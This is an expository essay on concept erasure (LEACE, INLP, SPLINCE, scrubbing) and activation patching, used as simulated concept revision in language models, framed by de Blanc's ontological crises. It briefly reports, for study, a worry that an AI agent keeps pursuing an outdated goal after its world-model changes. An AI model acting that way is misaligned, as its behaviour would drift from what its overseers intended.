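# Concept erasure and activation patching as simulated concept revision inside language models

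## What concept revision is, and how an edit can imitate it

Concept revision is a change in the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. A concept here is a distinction the agent draws and uses, such as insulin versus other drugs. Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, also draw distinctions. Researchers can now change these by altering the numbers inside a running model so that a concept disappears, splits in two or is replaced by another, and then observe how the model behaves. The edit does not involve any discovery by the model, but while it lasts the model works with a different set of concepts, roughly like an agent that has just learned that one of its concepts was crude or empty.

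The interest in that position comes mostly from a worry about goals, which de Blanc set out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose a programmer builds an agent around an ontology, meaning a model of the states the world can be in and how actions lead from one to another, and writes its goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each state. An agent must be able to improve its ontology to be very capable, so a useful one will at some point replace it with a better one. But the utility function covers only the old states. De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious which states the goal favours.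 De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

De Blanc rejected the easy solution of defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. The people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate.

His own proposal was to translate states of the new ontology into states of the old one. If a map $\phi$ takes each new state to an old state (or to a probability distribution over old states), the agent can value a new state $s$ at $U(\phi(s))$, where $U$ is its original utility function. To find $\phi$, he looked for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either ontology stand in for the other. Translating a state into the other ontology, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly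 the same result as predicting directly. What the agent would see in each state should also match. He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four locations, wants to be at the right end, and then learns that there are five. The best map his program found sent the ends to the ends, and the new middle location to the second and third old ones with probabilities of about one half each. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other location got 0, which is the answer most people would want.

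The example favors the method, though, because the right end exists in both corridors and the agent can see when it is there. If the goal had been to stand in the third location, the same map would give the fourth location in the new corridor a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. The calculation doesn't determine whether that is what the programmer meant by "third". De Blanc called the method ad hoc, limited to a certain class of ontologies and intractable for large ones. He meant it to start work on the problem.

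Humans face this problem too. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild aims that no longer make sense. It lists worse possibilities for an artificial agent, including that the agent keeps pursuing its old goal after it has stopped believing in the world that goal described.

### Four kinds of revision

De Blanc wrote out both of his ontologies in full, as matrices. Nobody can do that for a language model, but researchers can find and change single concepts inside one, so a list of the ways a single concept can change is useful. The history of science provides such a list, and Votsis covers most of it in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*.

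Elimination happens when a concept turns out to correspond to nothing. Chemists once held that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, but no such substance exists, and they dropped the concept. Votsis cautions that an empty concept may have carried true relations with it. Caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, does not exist either, but its defenders were right that bodies expand when they take up heat, and the modern account in terms of kinetic energy keeps that relation. This matters for anyone who wants to imitate elimination, because a good elimination removes the posited thing but keeps much of what people had associated with it.

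Refinement redraws a concept's boundary. The ancient planets were Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, the Sun and the Moon, because all seven wander against the fixed stars. The modern concept drops the Sun and the Moon and adds the Earth, Uranus and Neptune.

In splitting, one concept becomes two. The usual example is mass, which is a single quantity in classical physics. According to Votsis, relativity divides it into rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which depends on the observer. But Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, argues that special relativity supports treating mass as a characteristic property of the object, against philosophers who hold that the word changed its reference between the two theories. If that is right, "mass" may have referred to rest mass all along, and the apparent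 split is closer to a clarification. Galileo's division of speed into average and instantaneous velocity is a less disputed example.

Replacement happens when one category takes over another's role. Joseph Priestley described a gas as dephlogisticated air, or air with the phlogiston removed, and Antoine Lavoisier described the same gas as oxygen. The two concepts shared much of their role in explaining combustion, but Lavoisier's belonged to a new theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* reports Thomas Kuhn's view that the terms of a theory define one another, so changing one affects related terms. An edit to a model usually changes one concept and leaves related concepts as they were, so it imitates a much simpler change than most scientific revolutions.

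Votsis also counts merging concepts and introducing new ones as concept revision, as astronomers did when they posited Neptune to explain disturbances in the orbit of Uranus. Edits are of little use for introducing a concept that a model has never formed, because the model contains no example of it for a researcher to copy.

### Referent and description

Whether a goal survives any of these changes depends on what the goal was about. It may have been about the description the agent used to pick something out, or about the intended referent, the thing in the world that somebody meant the goal or word to pick out.

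A speaker can refer to something while holding false beliefs about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) retells a standard example from Saul Kripke, in which Fred believes that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. When Fred says "Einstein was a genius", he is talking about Einstein and has a false belief about him. One family of theories holds that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker attaches to it. If "inventor of the atomic bomb" is all Fred attaches to the name, these theories imply that he is talking about Oppenheimer, which almost nobody accepts. John Searle defended descriptions by arguing that a name refers to whoever fits most of what the speaker associates with it, so one error need not change the referent.

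De Blanc's map in effect fits Searle's view. It pairs each old state with whatever in the new ontology best matches its whole pattern of behaviour, regardless of how anyone labels the states. This will often find the intended referent, but it will fail when the old pattern was badly wrong, which is just when revision matters most. The corresponding empirical question for a language model is whether its behaviour still tracks the thing the instruction was about after somebody changes the description inside the model.

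### Activations, concept directions and probes

To change a description inside a model, a researcher has to know where it is. A transformer, the standard design for language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a list of numbers called the activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now common picture of how the layers communicate, in which each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream, does some computation and adds its result back in. At any point, the residual stream is the sum of the original token's representation and everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Information that a layer writes there stays until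 another layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction of the next token directly from this vector.

This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. Change it after layer 20, and every later layer works from the changed version.

The other thing that makes editing possible is that many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is an activation, then

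$$h = (h \cdot v)\,v + h_\perp .$$

$h \cdot v$ measures how far the activation extends along the concept direction, and $h_\perp$ is the rest of the activation. An edit can change $h \cdot v$ without changing $h_\perp$.

Researchers find such directions by comparison. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 1,200 for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, since these probably reflected something other than emotion. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which they could use as a probe (a small classifier, or here just a projection, that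 reads a concept off an activation).

The team also tested whether the vectors affected the model's preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into ratings, as in chess. The strength of the "blissful" vector on an activity correlated with its rating at 0.71, and that of "hostile" at −0.74. The team then added a vector to the activations on half the activities and left the other half unchanged as controls. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the edited activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the better a vector had predicted preferences, the more it shifted them (r = 0.85). *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) found the vectors and their correlation with preferences in a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, so these findings do not seem specific to one company's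 model.

### How far the linear picture holds

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts lie along directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false. Transformers place the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, for instance, and no single direction captures a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because any counterexample can count as one of the exceptions. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore suggest asking about one feature at a time, in a given model, at a given layer, on given data. The same approach seems right for edits, because a direction that works in one setting is evidence about that setting.

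The choice of feature can matter a great deal. One much-studied small model learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, and these were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. The model represented the stones by a distinction the researchers had not at first thought of, so an attempt to erase "black versus white" would have targeted a concept the model did not quite have.

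Lee and colleagues also stress the difference between a concept that a probe can read and one that the model uses. A probe's success shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see the output change to match, as in the emotion experiment.

Directions also overlap. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). Changing one direction therefore disturbs others a little. The estimate of a direction can also be impure, because it includes other concepts that happen to occur alongside the intended one in the examples (*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, 2026).

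The most troubling evidence is that what a direction represents can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They fitted it partly on prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite, so that it would not merely track which answer the model was about to give. Then they replayed conversations in which an AI comes to endorse claims about its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. The direction still separated true from false answers to general science questions in the same way, but on questions about the conversation's topic the answers switched sides, with false ones now on the "true" side. In separate tests, the same steering edit sometimes had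 opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The researchers tried only a few conversations, and they suspect that the model is playing a role rather than changing its mind. Still, anyone who estimates a "truth direction" before a conversation starts and uses it to edit the model on turn ten may be editing something else.

### Why edit activations, and which edit goes with which revision

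The main problem with retraining a model until it has the revised concept is that retraining changes too much at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and the differences go well beyond the assistant's replies. Signs of empathy or safety concern appear inside the trained model while it is still processing the user's message. If behaviour shifts after such a broad change, it is hard to say which concept was responsible. The same paper also makes a narrower change, swapping two concepts by exchanging an activation's readings along their two vectors, which leaves everything at right angles to both unchanged.

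Such an edit is quick because it needs no further training, and reversible because it leaves the model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Researchers can apply the same edit to thousands of prompts, then run a control edit of the same size in an unrelated direction to check that the effect does not come from just any disturbance. The edit changes a precise direction, but because directions can overlap, it may not isolate a single concept. It is also unclear whether an imposed change resembles one that a model would reach by learning.

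The table pairs each kind of revision with the edit that comes closest to it. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest affine edit (a linear map plus a constant shift) that prevents linear probes from predicting the concept better than a constant guess. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on a different input.

| Revision | Example | Closest internal edit | What the edit leaves untouched |
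|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Phlogiston | Subtract the component along the concept direction, or apply LEACE | The weights, and any trace of the concept that a linear probe cannot read |
| Refinement | "Planet" loses the Sun and gains the Earth | Shift the component for the disputed cases only | The clear cases, and the rule in the weights that drew the old boundary |
| Splitting | Mass into rest mass and relativistic mass | Separate the cases along a second direction | The later layers, which may have no use for the new distinction |
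| Replacement | Dephlogisticated air gives way to oxygen | Swap one concept's component for the other's, or patch in an activation from a run about the other | After a swap, the rest of the activation, including associations of the old concept |

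## Removing a concept: linear erasure and LEACE

Elimination looks like the easiest revision to imitate, since the researcher only has to take something away. The plainest edit for this is directional ablation. If $d$ is a concept direction of length 1 and $x$ is an activation, the edited activation is

$$x' = x - a\,d\,d^{\top}x .$$

The edit multiplies the activation's component along $d$, which is $d\,d^{\top}x$, by $1-a$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $a=1$ the component disappears. With $a=2$ it changes sign, so an activation that pointed towards the concept now points equally far away from it. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes both settings and points out that a researcher can build either into the model's weights, so that the edit adds no computation when the model runs.

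Only $a=1$ removes information, because at any other setting dividing the component by $1-a$ recovers the original activation. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) generalizes this to any edit that multiplies activations by an invertible matrix $A$. For every probe with weights $w$ on the old activations, a probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ on the new ones works equally well. So reducing a concept to a tenth of its strength, or flipping its sign, may change what the model does, but a newly trained probe will detect the concept about as well as before.

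Even with $a=1$, the result depends on the choice of $d$. The usual choice is the difference between the average activation on texts with the concept and the average on texts without it. Using the weights of a trained probe as $d$ can leave the concept readable after ablation. Explaining why requires a definition of successful erasure.

### Linear guardedness

Most of this research uses a definition from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) that generalises an earlier one. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear probe predicts the concept's labels better than a constant guess, which gives the same answer for every input, such as "30% likely to be a noun". "Better" means a lower average loss, and the condition must hold for every loss function that is convex in the probe's output, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

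Let $\mu_i$ be the average activation for class $i$ and $\mu$ the average over all inputs. Belrose and colleagues proved that guardedness holds exactly when $\mu_i=\mu$ for every class $i$.

One half of the proof shows that if all classes have the same mean, no linear probe can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. A linear probe outputs $b+Wx$, so its average output on class $i$ is $b+W\mu_i$. If all the class means equal $\mu$, this average is $b+W\mu$ for every class. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss on a class is at least the loss of the average output, so the probe does no better than always guessing $b+W\mu$.

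The other half shows that unequal means always give a probe something to use. Take the best constant guess under cross-entropy and ask whether small weights would improve it. Let $Z_i$ be 1 for inputs in class $i$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p_i - Z_i)X] = p_i(\mu-\mu_i) = -\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z_i).$$

If class $i$ has a different mean from the rest, this gradient is not zero, and a small step in the weights lowers the loss. The same expression shows that equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between activations and labels. So a claim about every possible linear probe reduces to a claim about a few averages, which a researcher can compute and change.

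Guardedness can leave information about the concept in the activations. It requires the classes to have equal means, but they can still be spread differently. If one class sits near the origin and the other lies far out on both sides of it, a probe that can measure distance will tell them apart. Even a linear score can keep some information. Suppose class A takes the values −1, −1 and 2, and class B takes 1, 1 and −2. Both average zero, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing, but the rule "positive means B" is right two times out of three. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make a similar point about rankings, and add that the guarantee covers the data used to fit the edit, not new data.

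### The LEACE formula

An affine edit $x' = Px+b$ changes the covariance matrix between activations and labels from $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$. The edit therefore achieves guardedness exactly when $P$ maps every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. For a two-class concept, these columns all lie along the difference between the class means.

Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. LEACE is the edit that meets the condition with the smallest average squared change to the activations. It has five steps.

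1. Centre the activation by subtracting the overall mean, which gives $x-\mu$.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by $W=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance of the activations and the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse. Now every direction in which the data vary has variance 1, and no two directions at right angles correlate.
3. Project the whitened activation onto the subspace that the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ span. This picks out the part that correlates with the labels.
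4. Unwhiten that part by multiplying by $W^{+}$, which returns it to the original coordinates.
5. Subtract it from the original activation.

In one line, with $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ for the projection in step 3,

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W(x-\mu).$$

Whitening matters because orthogonal features can still be correlated. When they are, the features that survive erasure partly predict the erased feature's value, and a small edit should restore that predicted value. After whitening, features are orthogonal exactly when they are uncorrelated, so an orthogonal projection finds the right part to remove.

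In the original coordinates, the resulting projection is usually oblique, meaning that it moves points onto the remaining subspace at a slant. The shortest way to a given subspace is at a right angle, but LEACE can choose the subspace because guardedness fixes only which directions must vanish. It picks one that lies closer to the data. Belrose and colleagues also proved that the same formula gives the smallest edit however one weights the dimensions when measuring size.

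For a two-class concept with mean difference $u$, and with an invertible covariance, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - u\,\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mu)}{u^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}u}.$$

LEACE subtracts along $u$, but the amount it subtracts depends on the activation's component along $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}u$, the direction of a least-squares probe's weights. Directional ablation uses one direction for both. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that ablating the mean difference is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, in which case the two directions coincide. Real activations rarely meet these conditions.

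### A worked example

Take two equally likely classes with means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and let the total covariance be

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The concept shifts only the first coordinate, but the two coordinates correlate. The mean difference lies along $u=(1,0)$, and $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}u=(2/3,-1/3)$. The amount to subtract is therefore

$$\frac{(2x_1-x_2)/3}{2/3}=x_1-\tfrac{1}{2}x_2 ,$$

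and LEACE sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2/2,\;x_2)$. The mean squared change is $\mathbb{E}[(x_1-x_2/2)^2]=2-1+\tfrac12=1.5$.

The orthogonal projection sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,x_2)$, with a mean squared change of $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]=2$. Both edits achieve guardedness because $x_2$ has the same average in both classes, and so does any linear function of it. LEACE changes the data less because it replaces $x_1$ with $x_2/2$, the best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$, while the orthogonal projection replaces it with 0.

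Now suppose a researcher instead ablates the direction of the probe's weights, $d=(2,-1)/\sqrt5$. The class means move to $(0.2,0.4)$ and $(-0.2,-0.4)$. They are closer together than before but still differ, so a new probe will find the concept again.

A practical drawback of LEACE is that its oblique projection can lengthen an activation, as when it sends $(0,1)$ to $(0.5,1)$. Early on, Belrose and colleagues found that applying LEACE at every layer of some models made activations grow until the computation broke down. They fix this by blending the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection just enough to stop the total variance from growing. Any blend of two guarding edits also guards, so the only downside is some extra change to the activations.

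### INLP, RLACE, SAL and amnesic probing

Ablating a probe's weights once can leave the concept recoverable, so the best-known earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the step. It trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the directions the classifier uses, and trains another on what is left, until a new classifier can no longer predict the concept. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would remove the only remaining dimension, leaving no information.

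INLP can remove many dimensions from a larger model. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from single layers of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words from the text around them. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17, the most it ever needs for 18 classes, because the overall mean is a weighted average of the class means, so at most 17 of their differences from it are independent.

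Two other methods came between INLP and LEACE. RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) trains a classifier and a projection against each other. It came close to perfect erasure of gender in BERT, but took about a hundred times as long as LEACE. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) projects activations orthogonally away from the main directions of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. Removing all of these directions achieves guardedness, but SAL ignores correlations between features. For two classes, it is the same as mean projection, which removes the difference between the class means. In the worked example, it gives the larger edit, $(0,x_2)$.

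*Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a student project, shows how a weak eraser can mislead. It used images that varied independently in layout, shape and stroke. Removing one INLP direction lowered a probe's accuracy, but the network still classified the images well. The project page suggests that the network has several routes to the same concept. It is also possible that the edit left much of the concept in place, because a concept with three values can need two directions.

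Researchers mostly use these tools to test whether a model relies on a concept. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which erases the concept and checks whether the model gets worse at its main task. A drop in performance alone is weak evidence of reliance, because almost any damage makes a model worse. So the procedure also removes the same number of random directions as a control, and in a further check it gives the model back the concept's correct labels to see whether performance recovers.

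In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran the procedure on BERT with several erasers. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any edit.

| Property erased | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
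| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the first two rows, the random control did more harm than INLP did. INLP used 779 projections for dependencies, which damaged the model too badly for us to learn anything about grammar from the result. LEACE did less harm overall, but clearly more than its control in every row. When the researchers added the correct labels back, accuracy recovered to about 97% after LEACE for all three properties, compared with 87% after INLP for dependencies. This is fairly good evidence that the model used the grammatical information LEACE removed.

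The choice of erasure method also affects conclusions about where a model uses a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Previous work had found that probes predicted part of speech best from the earlier layers. So the layer where a probe works best may be a poor place to erase a concept if the aim is to change the model's behaviour.

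### Concept scrubbing

If a researcher erases a concept at one layer, later layers may rebuild it from the information that remains. Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced along with LEACE, erases it at every layer. An edit at the first layer changes the activations that reach the second, so an edit fitted to the second layer of the original model may no longer match them. Scrubbing therefore fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through that layer, fits LEACE again on the output, and continues to the last layer. INLP is too destructive for this because using it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

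To test scrubbing, the team erased part-of-speech information from two model families, Meta's LLaMA and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. They fitted the edits on about four million tokens and tested them on another four million. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same rank at every layer. They measured how many bits the model needs per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column shows a baseline that predicts tokens only from how common each one is.

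| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised its prediction loss to about two and a half times the original value, while random erasure made no difference. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance.

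The conclusion is probably right, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. A model that had lost only its information about word classes should still predict better than a table of token frequencies. Even with LEACE, Pythia 12B did worse than that, and so did Pythia 6.9B, at 3.57. Some of the damage must therefore have another cause, perhaps that later layers receive activations unlike any in training. The control is also fairly mild. It removes as many directions as LEACE does, but random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions carry little of the total variation, while the directions that separate nouns from verbs may carry a lot. A fairer control would remove the same amount of variation.

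### Keeping what goes with the concept

A good elimination of a concept that refers to nothing real, such as caloric, keeps the true relations that were stated in terms of it. LEACE has no way to select those relations. It keeps the total change to the model's representations small, regardless of which changes matter.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE), requires $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ as LEACE does, but it also requires $P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}$, where $Y$ is some other label whose relation to the activations the researcher wants to keep. Among the edits that meet both conditions, it picks the smallest. If $U$ spans the whitened directions that don't correlate with the erased concept, and $V$ spans the directions that the edit must land in, the solution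 is

$$P = W^{+}V(U^{\top}V)^{-1}U^{\top}W .$$

Suppose that in the worked example the covariance with $Y$ points along $(1,1)$. SPLINCE must send $(1,0)$ to zero and leave $(1,1)$ unchanged, so it sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,x_2)$. The mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE, because SPLINCE must also preserve the covariance with $Y$.

Holstege and colleagues prove that if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), every edit that removes the same directions leads to identical predictions. The choice of edit does matter in an experiment on concept revision, because the later parts of the language model stay frozen.

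Their test used prompts about people in various professions. They scored each profession on how strongly stereotype links it to men and on how strongly the word itself does, as "waiter" does and "waitress" does not. They erased the stereotype score from the last layer and measured how much each score still moved the odds of "he" against "she". In Llama 2 7B, one unit of the stereotype score multiplied those odds by 3.59 before erasure and by between 0.79 and 0.85 after erasure with SAL, LEACE or SPLINCE, where 1 means no effect. One unit of the factual gender score multiplied the odds by 15.7 before erasure, 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE.

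So SPLINCE kept the factual signal, but it also made the model rely on that signal more than before. In Llama 3 8B, the same figure fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues also report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where most experiments on concepts intervene.

Erasure has a deeper limit when the concept to be removed is correlated with the information worth keeping. He and colleagues studied a medical case in which hospitals share a model's numerical summaries of chest X-rays. The summaries should help diagnose a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient has had a chest tube, but patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have had one.

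Suppose an edit hides the tube completely among patients with the same diagnosis. Then within each diagnosis, patients with and without a tube have the same mean, $m_1$ for a collapsed lung and $m_0$ otherwise. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of collapsed lungs among patients with a tube, and $\pi_0$ the share among the rest. The two groups' overall means then differ by $(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)$. Ordinary guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since $\pi_1\neq\pi_0$, $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, which removes the linear signal for the diagnosis.

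An edit therefore can't make the tube linearly undetectable both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping the diagnosis linearly readable. In vision models, He and colleagues found that a tube was still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis, and that LEACE had also made the diagnosis harder to read. They propose a variant that equalises means only within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The argument applies to any activations, though, not just those of vision models.

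This matters for concept revision because concepts that refer to nothing usually have real correlates. For example, whether a body is hot or cold predicts where people used to place caloric. A chemist would want a model to keep distinguishing hot bodies from cold ones after "caloric" was erased. LEACE is the wrong tool for that because it equalises the overall class means.

Other recent work tries to reduce the collateral damage by separating concepts before erasing any of them. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much erasing one concept with LEACE reduces a probe's ability to read another. They then adjust the activations to weaken these links. With this adjustment, accuracy on the worst-performing group of inputs rose by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage.

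Other work tries to remove the information that a linear edit leaves behind. *MANCE* (2026) applies a further edit after LEACE and tests it in 119 settings, 39 of which involve language models. But going beyond linear erasure can backfire. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) built a version of LEACE that makes covariances as well as means equal across classes, and trained image classifiers on the edited images. Ordinary LEACE always slowed learning. The stronger version slowed some networks even more at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped below that of networks trained on the original images. This happened because the stronger version transforms each class differently, and the networks had learned to recognise the transformation.

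### What elimination amounts to here

LEACE keeps the overall mean of the activations unchanged. After it erases part of speech, a linear probe can do no better than assign every word the same probabilities, matching how common nouns, verbs and other parts of speech are overall. This is like being unable to tell which words are nouns, which differs from concluding that there are no nouns, as chemists did about phlogiston when they decided that no substance contained it.

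Adding the same constant vector to every activation does not affect guardedness, so a researcher could apply LEACE and then shift all the activations so that their mean matches that of the class without the concept. In the worked example, if that class has mean $(-1,0)$, the edit becomes $(x_2/2-1,\;x_2)$, and the mean squared change rises from 1.5 to 2.5. This larger edit seems a better imitation of an empty concept.

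*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark, uses LEACE to estimate how much a concept affects a model's predictions, but only on a disease-detection task, because there a value of 0 naturally means that a symptom is absent. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that edits that set a concept to another value achieved their intended effect more completely and reliably than edits that remove the concept, even when the two methods were otherwise nearly identical.

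Neither version gives the model a theory of why the concept seemed to work. The chemists who dropped phlogiston could explain its apparent success, because they knew that burning takes up oxygen from the air, and they could use that explanation to decide which old beliefs to keep. An erased model's weights still hold the associations it learned around the concept, and nothing marks them as mistaken. If the model abandons a goal after the edit, the experiment shows that its behaviour depended on the concept or on something else the edit removed. It doesn't show what the model would do if it learned that the concept was empty.

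Retraining the rest of the system can also partly undo the effect of erasure. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. A later section covers other ways concepts can return.

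### Tests on narrower concepts

Belrose and colleagues acknowledged that part of speech is a very broad concept and that bits per byte is a crude measure of behaviour. They called for experiments on concepts "much narrower than part-of-speech", with behavioural tests of whether scrubbing changes the model as expected. Other researchers have since run such experiments, but mostly on small models or with other kinds of erasure.

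The closest match is *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025). Kumon and Yanaka trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, while in the test sentences they modified indirect objects or subjects. The full model translated 47% of the new indirect-object sentences correctly, and a pruned part of it reached 91%. Kumon and Yanaka then scrubbed either all information about phrase structure or only information about one kind of attachment.

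Scrubbing all phrase structure reduced the pruned model's accuracy to nearly zero. For indirect objects, scrubbing only the matching kind of attachment did much less damage, so the model must have had another way to get many of those sentences right. For subjects, scrubbing only the matching kind did almost as much damage as scrubbing all phrase structure. Scrubbing information about phrases attached to direct objects considerably improved accuracy on the subject sentences, especially for the logical formulas. The model seems to have tied such phrases too closely to direct objects, and it did better without the distinction. Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model benefiting from the loss of a crude concept.

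In checks of the edit itself, a linear probe almost never recovered the full set of labels for a sentence after scrubbing. Performance on word-by-word translation, which needs no grammar, fell only from 90.1% to 88.8% in the full model. The main limit is scale, since the models had six layers and were trained on artificial sentences with a small vocabulary.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT. Its control was the fairer kind, a random edit that removed as much variation as LEACE. The edits passed 8 of 11 checks that they affected the right tasks and spared the others. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on one task from 59% to 45.7%. These concepts are narrower than part of speech, though sentiment is quite broad. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023)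 used LEACE to locate grammatical gender and verb number (singular or plural), and measured how much other information survived. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) applied LEACE to larger models, where the concept was whether a text is political.

The most thorough behavioural tests come from a neighbouring field, which tries to erase knowledge of a single subject from a model's weights. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the erasure of eleven concepts in two models, much more fully than any LEACE experiment has. It measures whether the edited model can still answer open questions about the concept, how well it does on similar subjects and general knowledge, whether it still writes coherently, and how easily further training restores the knowledge.

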